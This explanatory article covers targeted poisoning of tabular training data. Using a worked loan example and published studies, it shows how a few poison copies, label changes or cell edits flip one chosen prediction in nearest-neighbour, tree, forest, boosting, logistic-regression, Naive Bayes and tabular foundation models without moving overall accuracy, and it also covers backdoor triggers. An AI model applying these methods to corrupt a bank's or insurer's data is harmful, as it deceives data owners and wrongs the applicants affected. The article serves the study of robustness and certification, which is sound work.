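# Targeted poisoning of tabular training data: how changed training tuples cause one chosen tuple to be misclassified, and how the attacker's budget limits this

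## What does it mean to poison a table against one target tuple?

In targeted poisoning, an attacker changes part of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misclassifies one chosen case, while its other predictions stay almost the same. In tabular data, that case might be a loan application, an insurance claim or a patient record.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures of computer worms. Much of the later work concerns images. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, reviewed more than 100 papers on poisoning and focused mostly on computer vision. Part of the reason is that poisoning is easy for an attacker who controls the labels. According to NIST, such an attacker inserts several examples with the wrong label and the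 model learns that label. Researchers have therefore mostly studied the harder case, in which the attacker cannot change the labels, and have tested those attacks almost only on images. The easy case deserves more attention for tables. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, point out that labels are easier to corrupt than attribute values because label errors are common anyway, especially when the labels come from outside sources.

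### A loan table

Suppose that a bank has records of eight past loans and wants to predict whether a new applicant will repay.

| Tuple | Income (thousand euros a year) | Debt (thousand euros) | Years in job | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 5 | 8 | repaid |
| 2 | 55 | 10 | 6 | repaid |
| 3 | 48 | 4 | 3 | repaid |
| 4 | 70 | 20 | 9 | repaid |
| 5 | 30 | 18 | 1 | defaulted |
| 6 | 26 | 12 | 2 | defaulted |
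| 7 | 41 | 30 | 4 | defaulted |
| 8 | 35 | 25 | 1 | defaulted |

Each row is a tuple. Income, debt and years in job are the attributes, the columns used to make the prediction. A cell is one attribute value in one tuple. The last column holds the labels, which do not count as cells. A table of *n* tuples and *d* attributes has *n* × *d* cells, so this one, with *n* = 8 and *d* = 3, has 24 cells and 8 labels.

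A learner is a procedure that turns such a table into a model, which assigns labels to new tuples. One of the simplest learners is the 3-nearest-neighbour rule. Its model finds the three training tuples closest to the new one, using straight-line distance on the unscaled values, and returns the label that most of them have.

The target tuple describes a new applicant who has an income of 34, a debt of 16 and two years in the job, and who would default. The closest training tuples are number 5 at a distance of 4.6, number 6 at 8.9 and number 8 at 9.1. All three are labelled "defaulted", so the model correctly predicts "defaulted". The applicant would prefer the prediction to be "repaid".

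### The attack, step by step

Gupta and colleagues also consider a loan applicant who wants the bank's model to approve the loan, and they describe the attack as a game between victim and attacker. A slightly more general version of the game follows.

1. The bank holds a clean table *S*. The attacker knows the target tuple *t* and its true label *y*.
2. The attacker makes at most *b* changes to *S*, which gives a poisoned table *S′*. The number *b* is the budget.
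3. The bank runs its learner on *S′* and obtains a model.
4. The model predicts a label for *t*, whose attribute values the attacker has left alone. The attack succeeds if the predicted label is wrong.

A flip is a change of the target tuple's predicted label from right to wrong. A label change is an edit to a training label, which much of the literature calls a "label flip".

The attack is targeted because the attacker knows *t* at step 2 and the learning algorithm does not, as formalized in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021). Classical learning theory assumes that the training data and the test example are independent of each other. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) notes that this assumption fails once somebody edits the training data with the test example in mind. The attacker can use the whole budget on one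 point, while the bank has to guard every point. However, Cinà and colleagues expect an attack on one test instance to fail on others, even others of the same class.

Researchers make very different assumptions about what the attacker knows beyond the target itself. The default attacker of Gao and colleagues knows even the random numbers that the learner will draw, while the attacker of Gupta and colleagues knows only the model's family. The attacker in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) needs no knowledge of the model, only the target's attribute values and write access to the data. Alparslan tests the attack on tabular foundation models, which are pretrained and read the labelled tuples when they make a prediction. These models skip step 3, so the poisoned table directly affects step 4.

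### Three attacks that resemble it

General poisoning also changes the training data, but it aims to lower the accuracy of the whole model. NIST calls this availability poisoning and says defenders can usually detect it from standard performance metrics. Those metrics are little help against a targeted attack. In Alparslan's experiments, changing a single tuple was often enough to flip the target's predicted class, but the AUC (a measure of how well the model separates the two classes) on the remaining test tuples moved by at most 0.001 on average.

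Evasion changes the tuple to be classified and leaves the training data unchanged. If the applicant above declares an income of 55 instead of 34, the three nearest neighbours become tuples 2, 3 and 1, and the unpoisoned model predicts "repaid".

A backdoor attack requires changes to both the training data and the tuple to be misclassified. The attacker plants a trigger pattern in some training tuples and gives them the wanted label, and the model later misclassifies any tuple that carries the trigger. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, found that one altered attribute value can serve as the trigger, with success rates close to 100%. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, in *CatBack* (2025), built a single perturbation that covers both numerical and categorical attributes and achieved success rates of up to 100%. Neither result applies to the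 loan applicant whose tuple stays unchanged, because a backdoored model is meant to behave normally without the trigger.

### Five ways to count a change

A budget of five means little unless we know what kind of change it counts. Gao and colleagues define separate classes of attackers who replace training examples, change their labels, add examples or remove them. Budgets that count changed cells come from work on dirty databases. In *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data*, Bian, Ouyang and colleagues (2023) look for the fewest cells that an attacker must alter to change a prediction.

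| Edit | What the attacker does | Cost in insertions and deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | overwrites one tuple: up to *d* cells and the label | 2 |
| Insertion | adds one tuple with any values and any label | 1 |
| Deletion | removes one tuple | 1 |
| Label change | changes one label and no cell | 2 |
| Cell change | changes one attribute value and no label | 2 |

The last column measures attack size as in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), by the number of tuples that occur in only one of the two tables, clean or poisoned. Replacing a tuple counts as two, a deletion and an insertion. Changing a label also counts as two, because the tuple with the old label disappears and one with the new label takes its place. Changing several cells in the same tuple still counts as two in total.

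Papers differ in how they count a replacement against the budget. Gao and colleagues define another class of attack in which an attacker with budget *b* may remove up to *b* examples and also add up to *b*. This allows *b* replacements, which would count as 2*b* changes under Levine and Feizi's definition. The two budgets are still not interchangeable, because an attacker with budget 2*b* under Levine and Feizi's definition could also insert 2*b* tuples and delete none, while Gao and colleagues' class allows at most *b* insertions. Gao and colleagues remark that replacing is essentially as powerful as this combined class, except that it keeps the size of the table fixed. Alparslan prefers replacement for this reason, because the models he tests scale part of their computation by the number of tuples they read, and inserting tuples would have changed that number along with the content.

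A budget given as a percentage is even more ambiguous, because the same percentage allows different changes depending on the unit. A table of 1,000 tuples and 20 attributes, for example, has 20,000 cells. If an attacker poisons 1% of the tuples, they replace ten tuples and may change up to 200 cells and ten labels. If they poison 1% of the labels, they change ten labels and no cells. If they poison 1% of the cells, they change 200 cells, which may fill ten complete tuples or be spread over 200 tuples, so that a fifth of all tuples contain a false value. If 1% means ten insertions and deletions for every 1,000 tuples, the attacker can add ten tuples but replace only five, because each replacement takes one deletion and one insertion.

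Published figures can count changes differently. Levine and Feizi guarantee the predictions for at least half of the test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, against more than 600 label changes, or 1.0% of the training labels. A different version of their method covers arbitrary edits and guarantees the same share of predictions against more than 500 insertions or deletions of training images. Replacing an image takes one deletion and one insertion, so this second guarantee covers only about 250 replaced images.

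Shares also depend on the size of the table. The largest budget in Alparslan's experiments is five replaced tuples, which is 1.2% of his smallest table (432 tuples) and 0.2% of his largest (2,400 tuples).

### Robustness and certificates

The robustness of a prediction is the smallest number of changes, of a stated kind, that is enough to change it. In symbols, write *f*(*S*, *t*) for the label that the learner's model predicts for *t* after training on *S*. For a correct prediction *y*, the robustness is

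*r* = min { *b* : some table *S′* within *b* changes of *S* has *f*(*S′*, *t*) ≠ *y* }.

Gao and colleagues define it this way for classification, setting the value to zero if the model is already wrong and to infinity if no budget is large enough. The infinite case can easily arise. For example, if no tuple in the loan table had the label "repaid", no number of deletions could make the nearest-neighbour model predict that label.

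For the applicant in the example, one can work out the robustness by hand:

- **Label changes: 2.** The three nearest neighbours all defaulted, and two of them must change their label to give "repaid" a majority.
- **Insertions: 2.** Two poison copies, tuples with exactly the applicant's attribute values and the label "repaid", outvote tuple 5.
- **Replacements: 2.** The attacker can overwrite any two tuples with the same poison copies.
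- **Deletions: 3.** All four defaulters lie closer to the applicant than anyone who repaid, so the attacker must remove three of them.
- **Cell changes: 2.** Setting the incomes of tuples 2 and 4 to 34 moves both among the three nearest neighbours.

So the same prediction stays the same if any two tuples are removed, but relabelling two tuples can change it. Two labels are 25% of the labels, and two cells are about 8% of the cells.

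Robustness is useful to people other than attackers. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, search for the smallest set of training points whose deletion would change a prediction, and Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, do the same for label changes. Both propose that a person could use this set to contest a decision by showing that its points are mislabeled. Both also report that the set's size correlates imperfectly with the model's predicted probability, so a confident prediction may still depend on only a few tuples. An average over many predictions would hide this. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) makes the same criticism of attack research, where success rates over randomly selected test samples conceal how much harder some targets are than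 others.

Finding *r* exactly can take a lot of computation, in which case one can bound it from above and below instead. Any successful attack with *b* changes proves that *r* is at most *b*. The lower bound comes from a certificate, which is a proof that no set of changes up to a stated number can change the prediction. Certificates are available for several learners. Each one covers a single prediction, and Levine and Feizi distinguish it from older guarantees about average accuracy on test data, which don't guarantee the prediction for any particular applicant.

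A certificate against *k* replacements also covers *k* label changes and any number of cell changes spread over at most *k* tuples, since each of these is a special case of replacing those tuples. However, a certificate against *k* label changes does not cover any cell changes.

Authors differ by one in how they state these numbers. Gupta and colleagues report *r*, the smallest number of label changes that achieves the attacker's aim, and mention that others prefer the largest number that cannot achieve it, which is *r* − 1. (Their *r* also refers to a whole family of linear classifiers, so it may differ from the number for the learner that a given bank uses.) *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) uses the second convention. It defines the "certified radius" as the largest number of label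 changes that leaves the prediction unchanged, and calls a certificate exact if it gives that number rather than only a lower bound on it. Gao and colleagues mix the two conventions in one definition. They first explain a certified value *b* as a promise that *b* changes will not alter the prediction, but then require only that the attacker need at least *b* changes.

Here robustness, *r*, always means the smallest number of changes that is enough to change the prediction. A certificate of *k* means that *k* changes are not enough, so the largest possible certificate is *r* − 1. For the applicant, the largest certificate is one label change or two deletions. In an example from Bian and colleagues, an attacker must alter at least 100 cells to change a prediction, so the robustness is 100 cell changes and the largest certificate is 99.

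## How does changing a few training tuples change one prediction?

Changing two labels was enough to get the loan applicant misclassified because the 3-nearest-neighbour rule bases each prediction on only three training tuples. Other learners use more of the table for each prediction, so the attacker usually needs a larger budget. The budget needed depends on how much the target tuple's prediction relies on a few training tuples.

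The easiest case for an attacker is a learner whose model reproduces every training label. A poison copy matches the target tuple in every attribute but has a wrong label. The model must give both tuples the same label, so if it reproduces the copy's label, it misclassifies the target. One inserted tuple is then enough, however large the table is. Several popular learners for tables come close to reproducing every training label.

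### Nearest neighbours

If the bank uses five neighbours instead of three, the applicant's closest tuples are 5, 6, 8 and 7, labelled "defaulted", and 3, labelled "repaid". The vote is four to one for "defaulted". Changing one of the four "defaulted" labels makes the vote three to two, so the prediction stays the same. Changing a second gives "repaid" the majority.

Two poison copies are also enough if they overwrite the right tuples, such as tuples 5 and 6. The five nearest tuples are then the two copies and tuples 8, 7 and 3, so "repaid" wins three to two. Replacing only tuple 5 with a single copy still leaves three votes for "defaulted".

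Inserting copies works less well here. Each new copy has a distance of zero and pushes out the most distant of the five neighbours. The first copy pushes out tuple 3, the only neighbour with the label that the attacker wants. After two insertions the vote is still three to two for "defaulted", so the attacker needs a third copy. If tuple 3 had been among the three closest neighbours, two insertions would have been enough.

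In general, for an odd number of neighbours *k*, of which *c* have the correct label, the attacker needs to change *c* − (*k* − 1)/2 labels. Inserting (*k* + 1)/2 poison copies also works, unless the table already contains genuine duplicates of the target, which are just as close. Neither number depends on the number of tuples *n*, so a table of ten million tuples offers no more protection than a table of eight if *k* and the vote stay the same.

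### Trees and random forests

A decision tree splits the training tuples in two by comparing one attribute with a threshold, then splits each part again. The final parts are its leaves. A fully grown tree keeps splitting until every leaf contains a single label.

On the clean loan table, one split is enough because everyone with an income above 44.5 repaid and everyone below it defaulted. If the attacker inserts one poison copy of the applicant, labelled "repaid", the lower part contains that copy and four defaulters, so the tree has to split further. The usual rule picks the split that leaves the purest parts, which here separates debts of up to 17 from higher ones. A last split can then separate incomes above 30 from lower ones. The copy now has its own leaf, which covers incomes between 30 and 44.5 and debts of up to 17. The applicant has an income of 34 and a debt of 16, so they land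 in that leaf and the tree predicts "repaid".

A random forest grows many trees and takes a majority vote. Each tree learns from its own bootstrap sample of *n* tuples, drawn at random with replacement from the table of *n* tuples, so some tuples occur several times in a sample and others not at all. Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, point out that many popular implementations grow each tree fully, so that it fits every tuple in its sample. With enough trees, any given training tuple almost certainly occurs in most of the samples, so the forest fits it too.

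Applied to a poison copy, this argument gives a budget. The calculation is an original derivation and not a published result. A single draw misses the copy with probability 1 − 1/*n*, so a bootstrap sample contains it with probability

1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*.

The probability that a tree's sample contains the copy is 65.6% for a table of 8 tuples and 63.2% for a table of 2,400, which is already close to the limit of 1 − 1/*e* for large tables. Every tree that has sampled the copy puts the target in the copy's leaf and votes for the wrong label, so the wrong label gets about 63% of the votes even if all the other trees vote correctly. The exact share varies by chance, but in a forest of 100 trees, the copy has less than a 1% chance of appearing in half of the samples or fewer. One copy is therefore almost always enough for the wrong label to win, whatever the size of the table.

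A minimum leaf size makes the attack harder. If every leaf must hold at least five sampled tuples, the copy shares its leaf with genuine tuples. Suppose the leaf holds exactly five tuples and the genuine ones have the true label. The wrong label then wins only if the sample contains the copy at least three times, which happens in about 8% of trees. With three copies in the table, the sample contains them at least three times in total in about 58% of trees, so the wrong label wins the vote. Three is also the number of inserted copies that always suffices against five nearest neighbours.

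A genuine duplicate of the target with the true label also helps the defender. The duplicate and the poison copy end up in the same leaf, and whichever occurs more often in the tree's sample determines the leaf's label. By symmetry, each is more frequent in just under 35% of the trees. In the rest, the two are equally frequent or both absent. Trees that contain neither use other tuples, which mostly support the true label, so the prediction usually stays correct.

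An attacker can create poison copies only by inserting or replacing tuples, or by changing enough cells. If the attacker can only change labels, even the nearest tuple they can relabel will usually differ from the target in some attribute, and a fully grown tree can separate the two with a threshold. One label change therefore affects the target only in trees that sampled the relabelled tuple and still put both tuples in the same leaf. So a forest that fails against one poison copy may withstand several label changes.

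### Boosting

Boosting also combines many trees, but it builds them one after the other, and each new tree concentrates on the mistakes of the earlier ones. In AdaBoost, the oldest widely used version, every training tuple starts with the same weight. Wyner and colleagues give the steps that follow in each round:

1. Fit a tree to the weighted tuples.
2. Compute its weighted error *e*, the share of the total weight that belongs to misclassified tuples.
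3. Multiply the weight of every misclassified tuple by (1 − *e*)/*e*.
4. Add the tree to the final vote with a weight of log((1 − *e*)/*e*).

A poison copy usually contradicts the tuples around it, so the first trees misclassify it and its weight increases. If each tree's weighted error *e* is 10%, for example, each mistake multiplies the copy's share of the total weight by 1/(2*e*), or five. In a table of 2,400 tuples, the copy starts with 0.04% of the weight and reaches 26% after four mistakes. No tree with a weighted error of 10% can then misclassify it. A table a thousand times as large delays this by only four rounds. Real error rates change from round to round, and a single tree doesn't decide the final vote, but the example shows why a large table gives little protection if boosting continues for long enough. Wyner and colleagues recommend boosting large trees for many rounds, and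 treat the resulting model as fitting every training tuple.

Gradient boosting, the method CatBoost uses, fits each new tree to the errors that remain instead of changing weights in this way. The model then adds a small part of the tree's prediction to its running total. Common settings limit how closely the model can fit one tuple. A tree of depth six has at most 64 leaves, so in a table of 2,400 tuples an average leaf holds almost 40, and a poison copy has to share its leaf with many others. A penalty on large leaf values reduces the copy's effect further. However, the genuine tuples in the leaf have small remaining errors once the model predicts them well, while the copy's error stays large until the model has fitted it. Whether one copy is enough depends on whether this larger error outweighs the limits on fitting before training ends.

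### Logistic regression

Logistic regression multiplies each attribute value by a fitted weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability. Every training tuple contributes to the same few weights. Unlike a decision tree, logistic regression cannot treat one tuple separately, because changing a weight changes the predictions for other tuples too.

An influence function estimates the effect of one training tuple without retraining the model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took this method from statistics and applied it to modern machine learning. For a replaced tuple, their approximation is

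Δ*θ* ≈ −(1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ (∇*L*(*z′*) − ∇*L*(*z*)).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *θ* is the list of fitted weights, and Δ*θ* is the change in it.
- *n* is the number of training tuples.
- *z* is the tuple that the attacker overwrites and *z′* is the new one, both with their labels.
- *L*(*z*) is the loss on a tuple, a number that is large if the model gives its label a low probability. Training minimizes the average loss.
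- ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss, which describes how fast the loss rises as each weight increases.
- *H* is the Hessian, the average over all training tuples of the second derivatives of the loss. It measures how quickly the average loss rises when the weights move away from their fitted values.

Multiplying Δ*θ* by the gradient of the loss on the target tuple gives the approximate change in that loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that a positive influence means giving a training tuple more weight increases the loss on the test tuple, so the training tuple harms that prediction. In logistic regression, a poison copy always has a positive influence on the target, because the two have the same attribute values and opposite labels.

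The factor 1/*n* is each tuple's weight in the training loss, which is an average over all *n* tuples. The Hessian is also an average, so it does not grow with the table. If the table doubles in size and the new tuples resemble the old ones, one tuple has about half the effect.

According to Koh and Liang, a training tuple has more influence if the model fits it badly, or if its attribute values point in a direction in which the other tuples vary little. Similarity to the target is therefore a poor guide to influence. In their test with handwritten digits, many of the training images that harmed a prediction had the same label as the test image.

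The formula describes very small changes in a tuple's weight, but Koh and Liang tested it on the removal of whole training examples. For an image that a logistic regression had misclassified, they took the 500 training images, out of 55,000, with the largest estimated influence. They removed each one in turn and retrained the model, and the actual changes in the loss closely matched the estimates. The data were images, but the same learner is used on tables.

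The formula also gives a rough estimate of a poison copy's effect, which is again an original derivation. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the target's true label, and *q* the number of fitted weights. At the fitted weights, the gradients of all the training tuples average about zero, so losing the random tuple that the copy overwrites makes little difference on average. For a target with typical attribute values, one copy lowers *p* by about *p* × *q*/*n*. With ten attributes and a constant term, *q* is 11. In a table of *n* = 2,400 tuples, one copy therefore lowers a probability of 90% by only about 0.4 percentage points.

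By the same approximation, bringing that probability down to 50% takes about 48 copies, or 2% of the table. The true number would be higher, because each added copy has less effect as the model fits the earlier ones. For a table of 24,000 tuples, the estimate is about 480 copies, still 2%, whereas one copy is enough for a random forest with either table. Naive Bayes predictions also depend on many tuples, because the model multiplies frequencies counted over the whole table.

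These figures apply only to poison copies of a typical target. An unusual target is easier to attack, and the attacker may find training tuples that have more effect than a copy. Finding the smallest set of changes that makes a linear model misclassify the target is a separate computational problem.

### One to five poison copies in thirty tables

Alparslan tested the same attack on all of these learners except nearest neighbours and AdaBoost. The experiment included three trained models (a random forest, CatBoost and a logistic regression) and two tabular foundation models (TabICL and TabPFN). He used 30 public datasets from OpenML, an online collection of machine-learning data. Each dataset has two classes and 4 to 100 attributes, all numerical.

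Alparslan reduced every dataset to at most 3,000 tuples and divided it into five parts. Each part served once as test data, and the other four formed a table of at most 2,400 labelled tuples. He drew 1,480 target tuples from the test data, 50 for most datasets, balanced between the two classes. For each target, he replaced one to five randomly chosen tuples in the labelled table with poison copies. He then retrained the three models that require training and gave the foundation models the new table as input, without retraining them.

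A copy might affect the prediction even if its label is correct. To rule this out, Alparslan ran a control in which copies with the true label replaced the same tuples. Each model therefore made eleven predictions for each target: one without an attack, five with poison copies and five with control copies.

The table gives the percentage of predictions that flipped, averaged over the datasets. It counts only targets that each model classified correctly before the attack, which ranged from 1,159 for logistic regression to 1,316 for TabPFN.

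| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.7 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| TabPFN | 65 | 90 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| TabICL | 53 | 79 | 94 | 97 | 99 |
| CatBoost | 52 | 80 | 93 | 97 | 99 |
| Logistic regression | 1.8 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The wrong label caused almost all of these flips. In the control arm, only one target's prediction flipped across all datasets, models and budgets. Adding a single copy with the true label also corrected 79% of TabICL's wrong predictions and 84% of TabPFN's.

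The result for the random forest agrees with the bootstrap calculation. Alparslan used 100 fully grown trees, and only 16 targets were still classified correctly after one poisoned copy was added. All 16 had a genuine duplicate with the true label in the table. As expected, one copy changed the logistic regression's probability for the true label by a median of 0.3 percentage points.

Five copies flipped the logistic regression's prediction for more targets on some datasets than on others. They flipped 35% of the targets on a climate dataset with 432 labelled tuples and 18 attributes, and 24% on a dataset with 969 tuples and 100 attributes. On both, the model has many weights relative to the number of tuples, which increases the estimated effect of a copy. The highest rate, 56%, was on *creditcard*, a dataset whose rarer class makes up 0.2% of the tuples. The labelled table contained only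 four tuples of that class, so five copies with its label could outnumber them.

The averages for CatBoost and the foundation models hide large differences between datasets. On *Pulsar* and *wilt*, one copy flipped 59% and 73% of CatBoost's predictions but at most 2% of the foundation models' predictions. On *phoneme*, it flipped 98% of predictions for both foundation models and 23% for CatBoost. The two foundation models were vulnerable on similar datasets (rank correlation 0.80), but CatBoost's correlation with them was only 0.10 and 0.21. A bank therefore could not infer its own risk from the table or the learner alone. Alparslan does not explain why CatBoost and TabICL have nearly the same average.

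Each success with one copy proves that the prediction has a robustness of one replacement. This applies to about half of CatBoost's correct predictions and almost all of the random forest's. A failure proves much less, because Alparslan's attacker overwrote random tuples, and a better attacker could remove tuples that support the true label or choose more influential poison tuples. The low success rates for logistic regression therefore don't guarantee that its predictions are robust.

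That model was also the least accurate. Its average AUC without an attack was 0.885, against 0.922 for the random forest, 0.930 for CatBoost and about 0.96 for the foundation models. This comparison favours the foundation models because Alparslan kept only datasets on which both of them reached an AUC of at least 0.8, which excluded two of his 32 candidates. Because of this selection, the percentages describe only these 30 datasets, not tables in general.

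The absence of categorical attributes may also matter, because tables with a few coarse categories should contain more exact duplicates than tables with finely measured numbers, and genuine duplicates protect a target. All the models used their default settings, and Alparslan notes that trained models with stronger regularization, which penalizes a close fit, might change their predictions less often. The study is a single author's preprint from November 2026, although he has published the code and measurements.

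### Two routes inside the foundation models

The explanation for trees does not apply to the foundation models, because they have no training step in which they could fit the copy. Alparslan therefore measured what happens inside each model when it processes a poisoned table.

TabICL converts every tuple into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a small neural network then predicts the label from the target's embedding alone. A poison copy changes this embedding. Among the targets that flipped after one copy, the cosine between the old and new embeddings averaged 0.78, where 1 means no change in direction. With five copies, the average fell to 0.51. The average embedding of each class hardly moved, since the copy is only one of many tuples in its class.

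As a result, the target ended up among different tuples. Before the attack, about one of the 25 genuine tuples with the most similar embeddings had the wrong label. After one copy, almost 21 did for the targets that flipped, and fewer than seven for those that did not. Alparslan treats these neighbours as a result of the rotation, not its cause, because the final network takes only the target's own embedding as input.

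TabPFN comes closer to a nearest-neighbour vote. It gives every labelled tuple a weight, with all the weights adding up to 100%, and predicts the label with the larger total. One might expect a poison copy to win the vote on its own, but it usually did not. For the targets that flipped after one copy, the weights were on average as follows:

| Source of the weight | Before the attack | With one copy |
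|---|---|---|
| Poison copy | none | 31% |
| Genuine tuples with the wrong label | 11% | 45% |
| Tuples with the true label | 89% | 23% |

The copy thus increased the weight of unaltered, genuine tuples. When there were three copies, they received 72% of the weight, and the genuine tuples with the wrong label received only 24%. In most of these cases, the copies alone would have been enough to cause the misclassification.

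TabPFN may have flipped more often than TabICL at small budgets because the copy's label enters the vote directly in TabPFN, while in TabICL the copy first has to rotate the target's embedding. This gives a defender using TabICL only a small advantage, since two copies flipped more predictions in TabICL than one did in TabPFN. Alparslan observed the internal values but did not manipulate them, so the measurements show what accompanies a flip without proving its cause.

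Genuine duplicates also protected the foundation models. Before the attack, 17 of the 1,480 targets had at least one exact duplicate with the true label in the table, and a single poison copy flipped none of them. With five poison copies, only targets with three or fewer duplicates flipped. One target had 708 duplicates, and both models still gave its true label a probability of at least 99%.

### Why the other predictions stay the same

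An attack on one applicant would be easy to notice if it also changed the decisions for many others. How many other decisions change depends on the learning algorithm.

With *k* nearest neighbours, a training tuple can only affect the predictions for which it is among the *k* closest. Each prediction uses *k* of the *n* tuples, so a training tuple is used in *k*/*n* of all predictions on average. With five neighbours and 2,400 tuples, this is about 0.2%. In most of those predictions, the margin of the vote is too large for one tuple to decide the result.

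In a decision tree, the copy affects only the predictions for tuples that fall in its leaf. In the loan example, that leaf was fairly large, so another applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 would also have benefited from the attack. In a larger table, the thresholds are closer together and the leaf is usually smaller. A forest reduces the affected region further, because its trees draw different boundaries around the copy and a tuple is misclassified only where most trees give it the wrong label.

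Wyner and colleagues measured how random label errors change predictions. They placed 400 training points evenly in a square and gave 80 of them the wrong label. The correct label was the same everywhere in the square. A nearest-neighbour model, which copies the label of the closest training point, was right on 79% of the square. AdaBoost was right on 87% after 100 rounds and a random forest with 500 trees on 94%, even though both fitted all 80 errors. Dividing the wrongly predicted area by 80 gives an average of about 0.26% of the square per error for the nearest-neighbour model and less than 0.08% for the forest.

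The effect of wrong labels spreads even less when there are more attributes. Wyner and colleagues repeated the test with 20 attributes and 5,000 training points, of which 1,000 had the wrong label. AdaBoost misclassified about 14% of 10,000 new points after nine rounds, but only eight points after 1,000 rounds. Unlike these random errors, a poison copy lies exactly where the attacker's target will be.

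Logistic regression keeps other predictions intact for a different reason. Wyner and colleagues illustrate how one mislabelled point shifts the entire boundary between the two classes, while a model that fits each point locally changes only around that point. The shift affects every prediction, but in a large table it is so small that only tuples very close to the boundary change their predicted label. This protection weakens as the budget grows. An attacker who needs 48 copies moves the boundary much further than one who needs a single copy, and the predicted labels of other tuples that resemble the target may change too.

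For the foundation models, Alparslan checked the remaining test tuples directly. He reports that the AUC changed by at most 0.001 on average, and that no dataset's average changed by more than about 0.010. In about 0.5% of the individual attacks, the AUC changed by more than 0.02, and the largest change was 0.089. All of these attacks were on three datasets with a rare class, where a handful of tuples determine the AUC.

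He does not report the corresponding changes for the three trained models. AUC is also a coarse measure of collateral damage because it depends only on how the model ranks the tuples, so a few of the target's neighbours could receive a different label while the AUC hardly changes. The figures show that the attack largely preserved the overall ranking, but not how many other applicants received a different decision.

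## Does it matter how many attributes the attacker can change?

A poison copy matches the target tuple in every attribute, so an attacker must control every column of the table to make one. Many attackers have less control. For example, someone who works for one of the bank's data suppliers may be able to alter the incomes in past loan records but not the debts or the labels. The budget of such an attacker is best measured by the number of cells they can change.

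For Naive Bayes, an algorithm can find the exact minimum number of cell changes needed to cause the target to be misclassified. This number depends less on how many attributes the attacker can change than on how common the target's values are in those attributes.

### How Naive Bayes scores a label

Naive Bayes works with categories, so numerical attributes such as income first have to be divided into ranges. For each label, the model computes a support value. This is the label's share of the training tuples, multiplied by one frequency for each attribute:

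*S* = (*N*/*n*) × (*E*₁/*N*) × (*E*₂/*N*) × … × (*E*ₔ/*N*).

Here *n* is the number of training tuples and *N* is the number with the label in question. The matching count *E*₁ is how many of these *N* tuples have the target's value in the first attribute, *E*₂ is the same for the second attribute, and so on up to the last attribute, *d*. The model predicts the label with the largest support.

The following example has 100 training tuples, two labels and two attributes.

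| | Predicted label | Rival label |
|---|---|---|
| Tuples | 60 | 40 |
| Matching count, first attribute | 30 | 20 |
| Matching count, second attribute | 40 | 20 |
| Support | 0.6 × 30/60 × 40/60 = 0.2 | 0.4 × 20/40 × 20/40 = 0.1 |

Some spam filters use this kind of scoring, with words as the attributes. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, which combines statistics about individual words. Some of their attacks were targeted and kept a victim from receiving one particular email.

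### Two moves, and why one is enough

A cell change leaves the number of tuples with each label as it was. It can only move a matching count up or down by one, which gives the attacker two useful moves:

- **Raise a count of the rival label.** The attacker takes a tuple with the rival label and gives it the target's value in one attribute.
- **Lower a count of the predicted label.** The attacker takes a tuple with the predicted label that has the target's value in one attribute, and overwrites that value with a different one.

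In both cases the attacker should pick the smallest matching count, because a change of one makes the largest relative difference there.

Bian and colleagues prove that the attacker never needs to combine the two moves. Each lowering removes the same amount of support because the smallest count stays the smallest and the other factors don't change. The gain from raising never shrinks from one change to the next, because increasing one count makes a later increase in another more effective. The two moves affect different labels, so neither changes the gain from the other.

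An attacker who plans to mix raisings and lowerings can always do at least as well by using only one of them. If one more raising would gain more than a lowering, so would every raising after it, and the attacker should replace all the planned lowerings with raisings. If it would not, then none of the earlier raisings gained more than a lowering either, and the attacker loses nothing by replacing them all with lowerings.

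The algorithm is greedy, meaning it takes the best single change at every step. It counts how many lowering steps it takes to change the prediction, does the same for raising steps, and keeps the smaller number. It then repeats this for each of the other rival labels. With *m* labels, the running time is O(*nmd*), so it grows at most in proportion to the product of the numbers of tuples, labels and attributes.

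In the example, the attacker has to close a gap of 0.1 between the two supports. Lowering the predicted class's count of 30 reduces its support by 0.0067 per change. After 15 changes the supports are equal, and the sixteenth changes the prediction. Raising the rival's counts instead adds only 0.005 per change at first. After 16 changes both of the rival's counts are 28, and its support is 0.196, still short of 0.2. A seventeenth change brings it to 0.203. The robustness of the prediction is therefore 16 cell changes.

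### Why a rare value matters

The cost of lowering has a simple formula, which is an original derivation from the algorithm. Let *c* be the smallest matching count of the predicted label, and let *R* be the rival's support divided by the predicted label's support. If the rival has any support at all, lowering takes

⌊*c* × (1 − *R*)⌋ + 1

changes, where the brackets mean rounding down. In the example, *c* is 30 and *R* is one half, which gives 16. The result is never more than *c*. The number of attributes does not appear in the formula, except through its effect on *c* and *R*.

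Suppose the table also has a third attribute, in which the target has an unusual value. Three of the 60 tuples with the predicted label share that value, as do two of the 40 with the rival label. Both shares are 5%, so the new attribute favours neither label, and the predicted label still has twice the support of its rival. However, *c* falls from 30 to 3, and the attacker now needs only two cell changes, both of which can be in the third attribute. An attacker who can change only the other two attributes still needs 16.

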